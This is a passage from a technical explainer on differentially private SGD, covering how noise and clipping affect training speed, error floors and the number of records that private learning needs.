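| (η²/2)·c²·tr(HV)/B | Cost of batch sampling |
| (η²/2)·σ²·tr(H)/B² | Cost of privacy noise |

The trace tr(H) is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, or the total curvature over all d directions. It appears because the noise affects the average loss through curvature. A random push is as likely to go downhill as uphill, so the effect of the slope averages to zero, but at the bottom of a valley a push either way raises the loss. In a direction with curvature h, a push of length s adds hs²/2 to the loss. The noise makes s² equal to η²σ²/B² on average in every direction, and summing these contributions over all directions gives the last term.

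For a quadratic loss, whose curvature is the same everywhere, this noise term is exact. Gu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) prove a formula for any number of updates on such a loss in *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature*. For a single update, the formula reduces to the same term.

### The decelerator

The gain grows with η and the costs grow with η², so there is a best learning rate. At that rate, the expected fall in loss per record processed is

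½·‖G‖⁴ / ( B·GᵀHG + tr(HV) + σ²·tr(H)/(Bc²) )

Multiplying by B gives the fall per update. Bu and colleagues call the last term in the denominator the decelerator. Ordinary SGD has the same formula with σ = 0, so the decelerator accounts for the whole difference in speed. The factor c cancels from every term except the decelerator, because a higher learning rate can make up for shorter gradients but also amplifies the noise.

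To illustrate the formula, Bu and colleagues use GᵀHG = 100 and tr(HV) = 20,000. They set tr(H)/c² to 200 million for pre-training, which starts from random weights, and to 2 million for fine-tuning, which continues from an already trained model. With B = 1,000, these values give:

| | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B·GᵀHG + tr(HV) | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Decelerator, pre-training | 0 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
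| Progress relative to σ = 0 | 100% | 71% | 38% |
| Decelerator, fine-tuning | 0 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Progress relative to σ = 0 | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% |

Doubling σ quadruples the decelerator. In pre-training this nearly halves the progress of each update, while in fine-tuning it hardly matters.

These percentages assume that the trainer lowers the learning rate as the noise grows. In the pre-training example, the best learning rate falls to 71% of its noise-free value at σ = 0.5 and 38% at σ = 1. If the trainer kept the noise-free rate, progress would fall to 58% at σ = 0.5, and at σ = 1 the average update would raise the loss. Some of the apparent slowdown under noise may therefore come from a learning rate that is too high. A trainer can't calculate the best rate directly, because it depends on G and H, and estimating them from private data would leak information.

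### The best batch size

A larger batch shrinks the decelerator but raises B·GᵀHG, because it spends more records on a single step. The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

B* = (σ/c) · √( tr(H) / GᵀHG )

In the pre-training example, B* is about 710 at σ = 0.5 and 1,410 at σ = 1. In fine-tuning, it is about 71 and 141 at the same values of σ. This calculation holds σ fixed, but a larger batch would require a larger σ to keep ε the same.

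At its best batch size, B*, DP-SGD has the same denominator as ordinary SGD with a batch of 2B*. Bu and colleagues therefore describe the two as equally fast. This is true per record processed, but each SGD update uses twice as many records and lowers the loss twice as much.

Ordinary SGD also doesn't need such a large batch. In the pre-training example at σ = 0.5, SGD with a batch of 10 makes nearly eight times as much progress per record as DP-SGD does at its best batch size. Noise therefore reduces progress per record in large part by forcing the trainer to use large batches.

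### Curvature and the number of parameters

The formula contains the total curvature, tr(H), not the parameter count d. A direction where the loss is flat adds nothing to tr(H), however much noise it receives.

Other analyses use d directly. In *Automatic Clipping*, Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove a convergence bound that contains σ²d/B² multiplied by a single upper limit on the curvature in any direction. The bound is valid, but it accounts for noise as if every direction were as curved as the sharpest one.

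The total curvature can be much smaller than d times the largest curvature. Suppose the digit-recognition network with 71,010 weights has a curvature of 10 in 100 directions and 0.001 in all the others. Its total curvature is about 1,071, while d times the largest curvature is 710,100. Doubling the number of parameters by adding directions with curvature 0.001 would raise the total by only about 7%. This may be why Abadi and colleagues could add hidden units without losing accuracy.

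Curvature also helps explain why fine-tuning tolerates noise better than pre-training. Bu and colleagues estimated tr(H) while training ViT-Base, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 training images in 100 classes. To avoid computing all d² entries of the Hessian, they multiplied it by random vectors. In pre-training, the total curvature rose to a high level within five epochs and stayed there until about epoch 40. In fine-tuning, it fell quickly, and a batch of about 100 was enough for fast progress. They say they can't explain why the curvature changes this way.

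### Testing noise and clipping separately

Bu and colleagues compared plain SGD, SGD with clipping only, SGD with noise only, and DP-SGD, which uses both. They trained large image and language models with a batch size of 1,000.

| Data | Model | Stage | ε of the DP-SGD run | Slowdown from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | ViT-Base | Pre-training | 1 | Large |
| Python code | GPT-2 Large | Pre-training | 8 | Large |
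| CIFAR-100 images | ViT-Large | Fine-tuning | 1 | Small |
| Texts about restaurants | GPT-2 Large | Fine-tuning | 1 | Small |

Clipping alone barely changed the speed of training. In pre-training, both noisy versions were much slower than both noise-free ones. In fine-tuning, DP-SGD came close to plain SGD, and Bu and colleagues attribute most of the small remaining loss to clipping.

The comparison supports the view that noise is the main cause of slow pre-training, but it does not test the formula precisely. The pre-training and fine-tuning runs used different datasets, and the two image models differed in size. Bu and colleagues also chose learning rates from only four values. In three of the four tasks, the noisy runs used the highest of these, which was five to ten times the noise-free rate, so a higher rate might have narrowed the gap. For plain SGD, however, the formula predicts that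 noise should lower the best learning rate.

A later experiment shows that noise can be costly in fine-tuning too. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four language models for three epochs with a batch size of 64. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. One of the tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. These are the accuracies, where guessing would score about 33%:

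| Model | Plain | Clipping only | Clipping and noise, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 78.8% | 80.7% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.5% | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 74.6% | 78.3% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 54.1% | 63.9% | 32.4% |

Clipping did little harm and often helped, while noise lowered scores by 12 to 33 percentage points. The small batch is a likely reason for the loss from noise. With the illustrative fine-tuning values above and σ = 1, cutting the batch from 1,000 to 64 reduces progress from 98% of the noise-free level to 46%. Noor and colleagues also used the same learning rate for all three kinds of training, which may have disadvantaged the noisy runs. Fine-tuning therefore seems to tolerate noise well only when the batch is large enough.

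### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes a single update. Noise also changes the weights at which DP-SGD computes the next gradient, and Gu and colleagues show that this effect also depends on curvature. The derivation treats the records' gradients as independent draws from the underlying distribution. This assumption fits the first pass over the data better than later passes, when the weights already depend on the records.

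The most important approximation is that clipping changes the length of the average gradient but not its direction. Bu and colleagues justify this with their experiments, in which clipping alone barely affected training. If clipping does change the direction, the formula underestimates the harm from clipping and may attribute a slowdown to noise when clipping caused it.

### How clipping can bias or stall training

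Clipping can lead training to the wrong answer even without noise. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) gives an example in which a model with one parameter x has to fit three records with values −3, −3 and 9, and its loss on each is half the squared distance. The best x is the mean, 1, where the gradients are 4, 4 and −8, which sum to zero. Clipping at C = 1 turns them into 1, 1 and −1, so the next update moves x away from 1. With small steps, x settles near −2.5, where the average loss is about 22 instead of 16.

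Training can also stall. With two records at −3 and 3, the clipped gradients are 1 and −1 for every x between −2 and 2. They cancel, so the update contains no information about where in this range x should be. *Automatic Clipping* calls such a range a lazy region and also finds one in a small classification problem.

In *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023) work out how large the bias can be. If individual gradients vary around their average with standard deviation v, SGD with clipping norm C may be unable to reduce the gradient's length below roughly v or v²/C, whichever is smaller. Taking smaller steps doesn't lower this limit. Larger batches don't lower it in DP-SGD either, because DP-SGD clips each record's gradient before averaging. In *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD*, Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues (2025) likewise prove that training with a fixed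 clipping norm converges to a neighbourhood of the best solution, not necessarily to the solution itself.

Under some conditions, a large enough clipping norm C keeps the average clipped gradient pointing downhill. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (Mukherjee and Liu, 2026) assumes that every individual gradient is within some distance r of the average, in which case any C greater than r is enough. But a single unusual record can make r large, and raising C above it increases the noise.

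In practice, the bias is often much smaller than in these worst cases. When gradients are spread symmetrically around their average, the average clipped gradient still gives a direction that lowers the loss. Chen and colleagues found that gradients quickly became nearly symmetric during DP-SGD training on two real datasets. *Automatic Clipping* reports GPT-2 fine-tuning runs in which clipping shortened every gradient at every step, at settings that had given some of the best private results. Frequent clipping alone therefore doesn't indicate harm.

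A poor learning rate can look like clipping bias, because changing the clipping norm C can also change the step size. In one set of ImageNet image-recognition results that *Automatic Clipping* reproduces, doubling C lowered accuracy from 45% to 31%, and quadrupling it lowered accuracy to 0.1%. When most gradients are longer than C, doubling C also doubles the step, so these drops may be weak evidence about the gradient's direction. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) tested several clipping norms on a keyboard language model trained without noise, and norms below 0.001 harmed training. The paper attributes this to distorted gradients, but smaller steps could also have contributed.

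In *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Bu, Wang and Long (2021) give stronger evidence that clipping can harm training. They fine-tuned part of BERT, a language model, on another task, classifying pairs of sentences into three categories. With ordinary clipping, the loss did not fall during 54,000 updates, although accuracy improved. They then repeated the run but used a different method for the last 2,500 updates, multiplying all gradients by the same factor, which preserves the direction of their average. The test loss fell from 1.79 to 1.08, with the same privacy guarantee.

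The model trained with ordinary clipping was right 74% of the time, but it was so overconfident that its loss was above 1.10, the loss from giving each answer equal probability. The change of method fixed much of this overconfidence, while accuracy barely changed, at 73%. Clipping had therefore harmed the model's confidence estimates more than its choice of answers.

Bu, Wang and Long also prove that, as the learning rate approaches zero, noise no longer affects the path of training, while clipping still does. This is consistent with the one-step formula, in which the gain from an update is proportional to η and the progress lost to noise is proportional to η², so noise matters less as the steps shrink. The effect of any bias that clipping introduces in the gradient's direction remains because it shrinks at the same rate as the gain. Very small steps are rarely practical in private training,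 however, because covering the same distance takes many more updates.

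## Whether more noise slows training or raises the final error

The claim that stronger privacy delays convergence combines three statements:

1. At a fixed δ, sampling rate and number of steps, a smaller ε requires a larger σ.
2. A larger σ makes each gradient noisier.
3. With noisier gradients, training needs more steps to reach a given loss.

Privacy accounting establishes the first statement, and the second follows from the algorithm if the clipping norm and batch size stay the same. The third is less certain. Bu, Wang and Long's 2021 paper says that private training usually converges more slowly, but it also proves that noise has no effect on convergence in a certain limit. The formula for a single update doesn't show whether training reaches the same loss later or stops at a higher one.

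### A model with one parameter

Take a model with a single parameter x and a loss of x²/2. The best x is 0 and the gradient is x. Leave out clipping and batch sampling, and let s be the standard deviation of the noise on the averaged gradient, so s = σC/B. With z a standard Gaussian number, each update is

x ← (1 − η)x + ηsz

Squaring this and averaging over the noise gives

new E[x²] = (1 − η)² · old E[x²] + η²s²

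Each step shrinks the existing error by the same factor, whatever the noise, and then adds a fixed amount. The two effects balance at the error floor:

floor = ηs² / (2 − η)

After T steps from a starting point x₀, the expected squared error is

floor + (1 − η)^(2T) · (x₀² − floor)

The noise s affects only the floor, and the learning rate η alone sets how fast the error approaches it. At η = 0.1, the part of the squared error that comes from the starting point falls a hundredfold in 22 steps, whether s is 1 or 2. Doubling s from 1 to 2 raises the floor from 0.053 to 0.21.

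The noisier run might still seem slower if speed is measured by the number of steps needed to reach a target loss. Starting from a squared error of 1, training reaches 0.3 in 7 steps at s = 1 and in 11 steps at s = 2. It reaches 0.1 in 15 steps at s = 1, but at s = 2 the expected error never falls that low.

A lower learning rate brings the floor back down. At s = 2, η ≈ 0.026 restores the floor of 0.053, but the hundredfold fall then takes 88 steps, four times as many as before, so in this case doubling the noise does slow training. By the square-root rule, taking four times as many steps at the same σ also doubles ε, which cancels the privacy gain from doubling σ. Keeping the smaller ε over 88 steps requires doubling σ again, which raises the floor back to 0.21.

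| η | Steps for a hundredfold fall | s | ε relative to the first row | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 1 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 2 | ½ | 0.21 |
| 0.026 | 88 | 2 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 0.026 | 88 | 4 | ½ | 0.21 |

In this model, training longer doesn't offset the increase in error from a smaller ε. At half the original ε, the error floor is 0.21 regardless of the run's length.

A learning rate that shrinks during training removes the floor but doesn't solve this problem. If η is 1 at the first step, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on, then x after T steps is the average of T noise draws, with a squared error of s²/T. The convergence proof in *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Methods* also uses shrinking steps, but the paper states the privacy guarantee for each update separately and lets the number of updates go to infinity. At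 a fixed σ, the ε of the whole run therefore grows without limit. If ε is fixed for the whole run, s² has to grow in proportion to T, so s²/T doesn't change. At half the original ε, the error is 4/22 ≈ 0.18 after 22 steps and 16/88 ≈ 0.18 after 88.

### Noise builds up slowly in flat directions

A real model has many directions with different curvatures. In a direction with curvature h the gradient is hx, and the same algebra gives a floor for the loss of

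ηs² / (2(2 − ηh))

When ηh is small, this extra loss is about ηs²/4, so the curvature hardly affects it. In a flatter direction, the noise moves the parameter further from its best value, but the same distance raises the loss less. The curvature does determine how quickly the extra loss builds up, reaching about 86% of its final value after 1/(ηh) steps.

This helps explain why the one-step formula contains the total curvature while bounds for long runs contain the number of parameters d. The network in the earlier example has 71,010 weights, with a curvature of 10 in 100 directions and 0.001 in the rest. With η = 0.1 and s = 0.027, noise adds about 0.12 to the loss after 500 steps, 0.80 after 5,000 and 1.26 in the long run. Nearly all of this increase comes from the low-curvature directions. A short run may therefore end well before the noise has had its full effect, and a loss curve that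 looks level can rise slowly later.

### Why tiny steps do not help at a fixed epsilon

In the small-step limit of Bu, Wang and Long, every step uses the full batch and the product t = ηT stays fixed as η shrinks. Over that stretch the noise adds up to a random push with variance

T · η²s² = t · ηs²

At a fixed s, this vanishes as η goes to 0, leaving gradient flow, the smooth path that training would follow without noise.

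The proof is correct, but it holds σ fixed while the number of steps goes to infinity, so ε goes to infinity too. To hold ε fixed instead, s² must equal k²T/ε² for some constant k. The variance of the accumulated noise is then

t · η · k²T/ε² = k²t²/ε²

and the learning rate has cancelled out. The next table starts from the one-parameter example and keeps ηT at 2.2. The noise columns give the standard deviation of the accumulated push.

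| η | Steps | Noise at s = 1 | ε at s = 1, relative to the first row | s needed to keep the first row's ε | Noise at that s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 220 | 0.15 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.47 |
| 0.001 | 2,200 | 0.047 | 10 | 10 | 0.47 |

*Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime* (2024) holds ε and δ fixed as the learning rate shrinks toward zero. In this limit, private gradient descent approaches the solution of a stochastic differential equation, a path that drifts toward lower loss while random noise continually disturbs it. The noise remains in the limit, and the paper proves that the solution is itself (ε, δ)-differentially private. Its non-private baseline is the noiseless gradient flow.

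*Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020) finds a similar cancellation when the batch size also changes. It compares k steps at learning rate η, batch size B and noise multiplier σ with one step at kη, kB and √k·σ. Both process the same number of records at about the same ε and add the same total noise to the weights.

*Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent* (2021) shows that, for smooth, strongly convex losses such as x²/2, adding up the privacy loss from each step can overstate how much leaks to an attacker who sees only the final weights. Could very small steps protect against that attacker?

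In the one-parameter model with full batches, smaller steps don't reduce the final error at a given privacy level. If one record shifts the average gradient by C/B at every step, then in the long run it also shifts the final weight x by C/B. The noise in the final x has a variance equal to the error floor, so x is μ-Gaussian differentially private with μ = (C/B)/√floor. Solving for the floor gives (C/(Bμ))², which doesn't depend on the learning rate.

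### Raising the noise with everything else fixed

Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, use stochastic differential equations to study models with many parameters. When no gradient is long enough to clip, they show that the expected loss above its minimum is at most about

(initial loss) · e^(−at) + (1 − e^(−at)) · (ηdL/a) · (v²/B + σ²C²/B²)

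Here t is the learning rate times the number of steps, L is the largest curvature, and v measures how much individual gradients vary. The constant a sets how steep the loss must be when it is above its minimum. The bound holds only if a is positive. This condition rules out poor local minima, so the bound doesn't cover neural networks in general.

As in the one-parameter result, σ appears in the bound's error floor but not in its decay rate. When every gradient is clipped, the decay is slower, with a rate proportional to C/(v√d), but this rate doesn't contain σ either. If σ is inversely proportional to ε, the floor's privacy term is proportional to 1/ε². When privacy is loose, the batch-sampling term v²/B may be larger than the privacy term, in which case changing σ has little effect on the floor.

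A continuous-time equation is an approximation, and Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues note that it can become inaccurate at large learning rates. In the one-parameter model, the equation gives a floor of ηs²/2, which is 5% too low at η = 0.1 and half the true value at η = 1.

The tests of this result used two text datasets. On IMDB, a model with 10,001 weights learns from 25,000 film reviews to label a review as positive or negative. On StackOverflow, a model with about 5 million weights learns from 246,092 sentences to predict which of 500 tags belong to a sentence. The learning rate and clipping norm were chosen for each dataset at σ = 1, and then only σ was changed.

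| Dataset | η | C | σ | Reported ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 5 | 0.5 | 0.8 to 6 | 3.39 to 0.45 |
| StackOverflow | 3 | 0.25 | 0.37 to 1.73 | 1.15 to 0.25 |

DP-SGD diverged when ε was too small, but whenever it converged, the training loss fell at the same speed at every σ. In separate runs over a wider range of σ, the final loss followed the predicted 1/ε² curve. Test loss showed both patterns, although the theorem covers only training loss. Both text models are logistic regressions with convex losses, but a film-recommendation model with a non-convex loss behaved the same way.

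Every reported ε equals 2.712/σ for IMDB and 0.424/σ for StackOverflow, so the values follow the square-root rule, which understates ε when σ is small. One StackOverflow run with σ = 0.1 has a reported ε of 4.2, although a single appearance in a batch at that noise level already gives μ = 10. The experiments support a floor that grows with σ². That floor is proportional to 1/ε² only when σ is large enough for the square-root rule to hold.

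Loss curves from a different kind of model also level off at higher values when there is more noise. In *DP-aware AdaLN-Zero*, Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which learns to generate data by removing noise from corrupted examples, on hourly electricity use from one meter. They trained for 20,000 steps at four values of σ, with C = 1 and a batch size of 96. The table gives the root-mean-square errors for filling gaps in the series and for forecasting it.

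| σ | Error in filling gaps | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping or noise | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 0.03 | 3.03 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 3.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 5.79 | 1.64 |
| 0.2 | 6.81 | 1.65 |

The errors rise with σ, but not in proportion to σ or σ². Clipping may account for part of the large jump between the first two rows, since it shortened 56% of the gradients at σ = 0.03. The noise in all these runs is far too weak to give a meaningful privacy guarantee over 20,000 steps. Huang and colleagues also used AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, and theory predicts that noise affects training speed as well as final error with this optimiser.

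### Sign-based and Adam-type optimisers

DP-SignSGD uses only the sign of each coordinate of the noisy gradient, so every parameter moves by exactly η at each step. More noise makes the direction less reliable but doesn't change the step size. If the true gradient x is small compared with the noise's standard deviation s, the sign is right only slightly more than half the time, and the average movement towards the minimum is about 0.8·ηx/s.

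In the one-parameter model, doubling the noise therefore halves the speed. The floor is about 0.63·ηs, so it doubles, whereas under DP-SGD it quadruples. At η = 0.1 the two methods compare as follows, with approximate figures for DP-SignSGD:

| s | Steps, DP-SGD | Floor, DP-SGD | Steps, DP-SignSGD | Floor, DP-SignSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0.053 | 27 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 22 | 0.21 | 55 | 0.13 |
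| 4 | 22 | 0.84 | 113 | 0.25 |

Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues prove in general that, at strong privacy, the speed of DP-SignSGD is proportional to ε and its error floor is proportional to 1/ε. More noise lowers ε, so with this optimiser it both slows training and raises the final error.

Few people train with DP-SignSGD, but it is a simple stand-in for DP-Adam, which is popular for language models. Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by the root of a running average of its squares. When privacy noise dominates, that root is close to the noise's standard deviation s, so a learning rate of η is effectively about η/s. More noise therefore automatically shrinks the gradient's contribution to each step. In the IMDB and StackOverflow experiments, both DP-SignSGD and DP-Adam trained faster at larger ε, and neither diverged at small ε.

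The choice of optimiser may explain some of the disagreement about whether noise slows training. Raising σ makes the loss fall more slowly with DP-Adam. With plain DP-SGD, it barely changes the early part of the loss curve but makes the curve flatten out sooner.

With settings fixed, DP-SignSGD reaches a lower loss than DP-SGD when ε is below some threshold. On IMDB, this threshold fell as the batch size rose from 48 to 80. But the ranking depends partly on tuning, because a learning rate chosen at σ = 1 is too high for DP-SGD when there is much more noise.

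### Choosing a new learning rate for each epsilon

If the number of steps is fixed, a higher learning rate removes more of the initial error but lets in more noise. The next table gives the squared error of the one-parameter model after 22 steps of DP-SGD from x₀ = 1, first at η = 0.1 and then at the best constant learning rate for each noise level.

| s | Error at η = 0.1 | Best η | Error at best η | Part left from the start |
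|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.062 | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.065 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.035 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

At s = 4, tuning roughly halves the error. About half of the remaining error is there because training has not converged, and the rest comes from noise, so this run trains more slowly and ends with a higher error than the run at s = 1.

For general smooth losses, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues derive the learning rate that minimises their bound on the squared length of the gradient. At strong privacy, this rate is proportional to εn/(CT) for DP-SGD, so halving ε halves that rate. For DP-SignSGD, it doesn't depend on ε. At these rates, the bound is proportional to 1/ε for both methods, whereas DP-SGD's bound at a fixed rate is proportional to 1/ε². Because these bounds are on the gradient, they don't translate directly into a final loss.

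An earlier result is consistent with the factor n in that formula. *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* (2023) tunes hyperparameters on a small subset of the data and then transfers them to the full dataset. For DP-SGD, it derives a learning rate that is proportional to the dataset size when σ, C and the sampling rate are fixed. With Adam, leaving the learning rate unchanged gave better results.

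In the re-tuned experiments, the three optimisers reached similar losses across a wide range of ε, but DP-SGD did so only after a second learning-rate search. The first search on IMDB tried no DP-SGD learning rate below 0.5, and the loss rose sharply at small ε because the best rate there was lower. When Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues added rates down to 0.001, DP-SGD reached losses similar to the others'. They suggest that earlier comparisons in which DP-SGD deteriorated badly at strong privacy may have had the same flaw. However, each extra trial on private data uses some of the privacy budget.

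### Slower, worse or unstable

A learning rate that is too high can also make training look unstable. In the one-parameter model, training diverges only when η is above 2, whatever the noise, because each step then overshoots the minimum by more than the previous error. But if the floor is higher than the starting error, the loss rises from the first step even at a lower η. With x₀ = 1, η = 0.1 and s = 6, the expected squared error rises from 1 and levels off near 1.9. On a plot of a short run, this is hard to tell from divergence.

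Something similar may have happened in the IMDB runs. The learning rate stayed at 5 when σ rose from 1 to 6, which multiplies the privacy part of the floor by 36. After re-tuning, DP-SGD matched the other optimisers at noise levels up to σ = 271, so the large σ alone did not make training diverge. The "unstable" training was probably caused by a learning rate that was too high for the noise.

The right word for the effect of a larger σ therefore depends on the optimiser and on what else the trainer changes:

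| Optimiser and settings | Speed | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, everything else fixed | Unchanged | Higher, in proportion to σ² once privacy noise dominates |
| DP-SGD, lower η and more steps to restore the floor | Slower | Unchanged, but the extra steps raise ε |
| DP-SGD, best η for a fixed number of steps | Slower | Higher, but less so than at a fixed η |
| DP-SignSGD or DP-Adam, everything else fixed | Slower | Higher, roughly in proportion to σ |

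## How much data it takes to reach the underlying distribution

In the one-parameter model, neither a different learning rate nor a longer run could make up for a smaller ε. A larger dataset can. Since q = B/n, the square-root rule for σ gives a noise-batch ratio of

σ/B ≈ c · √(T·ln(1/δ)) / (εn)

At a fixed ε and number of steps, doubling the number of training examples, n, halves the noise in the averaged gradient, just as doubling ε would. The batch size cancels out, so it doesn't affect this noise. In the error floor that Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues derived, doubling n also cuts the part due to privacy to a quarter.

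"Converging to the underlying distribution" can mean taking more steps on one dataset, or collecting more records from the same distribution and training again. Taking more steps leads at best to the model that fits that sample. In general, only more records can bring the population loss down to its lowest possible value, with or without privacy.

### The rate for convex losses

Learning theory measures progress by the excess population loss, the gap between the model's population loss and the lowest one that any allowed parameters achieve. For convex losses, the best excess that a private algorithm can guarantee is about

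1/√n + √(d·ln(1/δ)) / (εn)

This formula drops constant factors. Its unit is the largest possible gradient length times the radius of the region that contains the parameters.

Estimating an average shows where the two terms come from. Suppose each record is a vector of d numbers with length at most 1, and the trainer wants the mean of the underlying distribution. The sample average differs from that mean by up to about 1/√n, because the records are a random draw. To make the average private, the trainer adds Gaussian noise. One record can move the average only by an amount proportional to 1/n, so the noise needs a standard deviation of about √ln(1/δ)/(εn) in each coordinate. The full noise vector's length is √d times that standard deviation.

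The privacy term falls as 1/n and the sampling term only as 1/√n, so the privacy term matters less as the dataset grows. With d = 1,000, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the two terms are equal near n = 11,500, at about 0.0093 each. At n = 1,000,000, the sampling term is 0.001 and the privacy term is about a tenth of that.

*Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) proved that a version of DP-SGD reaches this rate when the loss is smooth enough. The algorithm requires ε ≤ 1 and δ ≤ 1/n², and this limit on δ is stricter than the example's 10⁻⁵. With δ = 1/n², the privacy and sampling terms are equal at about 19,800 records, and at a million records the privacy term is about a sixth of the sampling term.

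Without privacy, a trainer can reduce the excess training loss to zero, so any excess that remains under privacy is due to privacy. The population loss has sampling error even without privacy, and that error can mask the loss that privacy adds. Earlier theory overestimated this added loss. When d grows in proportion to n, the best earlier bound on excess population loss fell only as n^(−1/4), whereas the 2019 result restores the ordinary 1/√n rate, up to logarithmic factors. Privacy can still add substantial loss at that rate. For example, at d = n = 10,000, ε = 1 and δ = 1/n², the privacy term is more than four times the sampling term.

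For a million records and d = 1,000, the 2019 algorithm takes 125,000 steps with batches of about 1,400, or roughly 177 passes over the data. Later work reduced this computation. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a minimum amount in every direction, *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020) reaches the optimal rate in time proportional to n if the losses are smooth enough, and n² otherwise. A private learner may therefore need many more records without needing many more passes over them.

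### Why every private algorithm faces this limit

The privacy term also applies to private algorithms that don't use noisy gradients. Bassily and colleagues proved in 2014 that every private algorithm has an excess training loss of at least about √d/(εn) on some dataset.

The argument is easiest to follow when δ = 0. Build 2^(d/2) datasets, each consisting of n copies of a single point, with the points well apart from one another. Suppose a private algorithm usually returns an answer close to the right point, say at least half the time on every dataset. Any two datasets differ in all n records, so switching from one to another can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^(εn). On the first dataset, the algorithm must therefore land near each of the other points with probability at least ½·e^(−εn). These regions don't overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most 1:

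2^(d/2) · ½ · e^(−εn) ≤ 1

This requires n to be at least about 0.35·d/ε, or 346 records for d = 1,000 and ε = 1. With fewer records, the algorithm must be badly wrong on at least one of the datasets.

Bassily and colleagues extend the argument to larger n by padding each dataset with pairs of opposite points, which cancel in the average. The padding dilutes the informative records, so the unavoidable error shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

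This counting argument fails unless δ is zero or exponentially small. For larger δ, the proof uses fingerprinting codes, which were originally designed to trace pirated copies. Such a code gives each record a pattern of d signs, chosen so that any accurate estimate of the average is noticeably correlated with at least one record. That correlation reveals that the record was in the data. A private algorithm can't reveal this, so its estimate must be inaccurate. The number of records needed to avoid a large error falls from about d/ε to about √d/ε.

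These lower bounds are for training loss. The 2019 paper extends them to population loss by treating the dataset itself as the underlying distribution. The private algorithm runs on n records drawn from the dataset with replacement. Its population loss is then its training loss on the original dataset, so the 2014 lower bound applies to it. The same record may be drawn several times, which weakens the privacy guarantee by a logarithmic factor.

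The upper and lower bounds don't match exactly, because the lower bound lacks the factor √ln(1/δ), which is about 3.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Both bounds also hold only up to constant factors. The lower bound is for the worst case, so a particular dataset may be much easier to learn from.

### The price of a smaller epsilon in records

Solving the rate for n gives the number of records needed to reach a target excess loss. The next table does this for d = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The rate omits constant factors, so comparisons between columns are more informative than the individual numbers.

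| Target excess loss | No privacy | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,450 | 2,660 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 27,200 | 41,900 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,210,000 | 1,400,000 |

For the loosest target, privacy at ε = 1 multiplies the data requirement by more than 14, and halving ε nearly doubles it again. For the strictest target, ε = 1 requires about 21% more records than no privacy, and halving ε adds another 16%. The percentage increase is smaller for the strictest target because it already requires a large sample, but the number of extra records at ε = 1 rises from about 1,350 for the loosest target to about 205,000 for the strictest.

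### Estimating the distribution itself

A model with low population loss has learned what its task requires, but it may have learned little else about the underlying distribution. Learning the distribution in the most literal sense means estimating the probability of every possible record.

Acharya, Sun and Zhang (2020), in *Differentially Private Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam*, settle how much data this takes when a record has k possible values, such as k diagnosis codes. They measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the true and estimated probabilities of any set of values. For an error of α with δ = 0, the number of records needed is proportional to

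k/α² + k/(αε)

A simple method achieves this by counting the records with each value, adding noise to every count and dividing by n. Each count needs noise of size about 1/ε. The k noisy counts add a total error of about k/(εn) to the estimated distribution. Setting this error equal to α and solving for n gives the second term.

The proof of the matching lower bound uses two distributions that differ only in which of two values gets an extra probability of about α/k. One can pair samples of n records from the two distributions so that only about nα/k records differ. A private algorithm can't reliably distinguish datasets that differ in fewer than about 1/ε records, so n must be at least about k/(αε). Allowing a small δ barely changes this result, whereas in the convex problem it reduced the dependence on dimension from d to √d.

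The sampling and privacy terms are equal when α = ε, so the privacy term is larger only if ε is smaller than α, the error the trainer will accept. For 1,000 diagnosis codes and an error of 0.05, sampling alone requires about 400,000 records. Privacy adds 20,000 at ε = 1, 200,000 at ε = 0.1 and 2 million at ε = 0.01. The total doesn't show differences between codes. The same noise distorts a count of 20 far more than a count of 20,000, which is one reason rare subgroups can get less accurate results.

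Even without privacy, estimating a whole distribution quickly becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. Twenty yes-or-no attributes have about a million possible combinations, so the first term at α = 0.05 is about 420 million records. If the attributes are independent of one another, the first term falls to 8,000 records.

### When the number of parameters matters less

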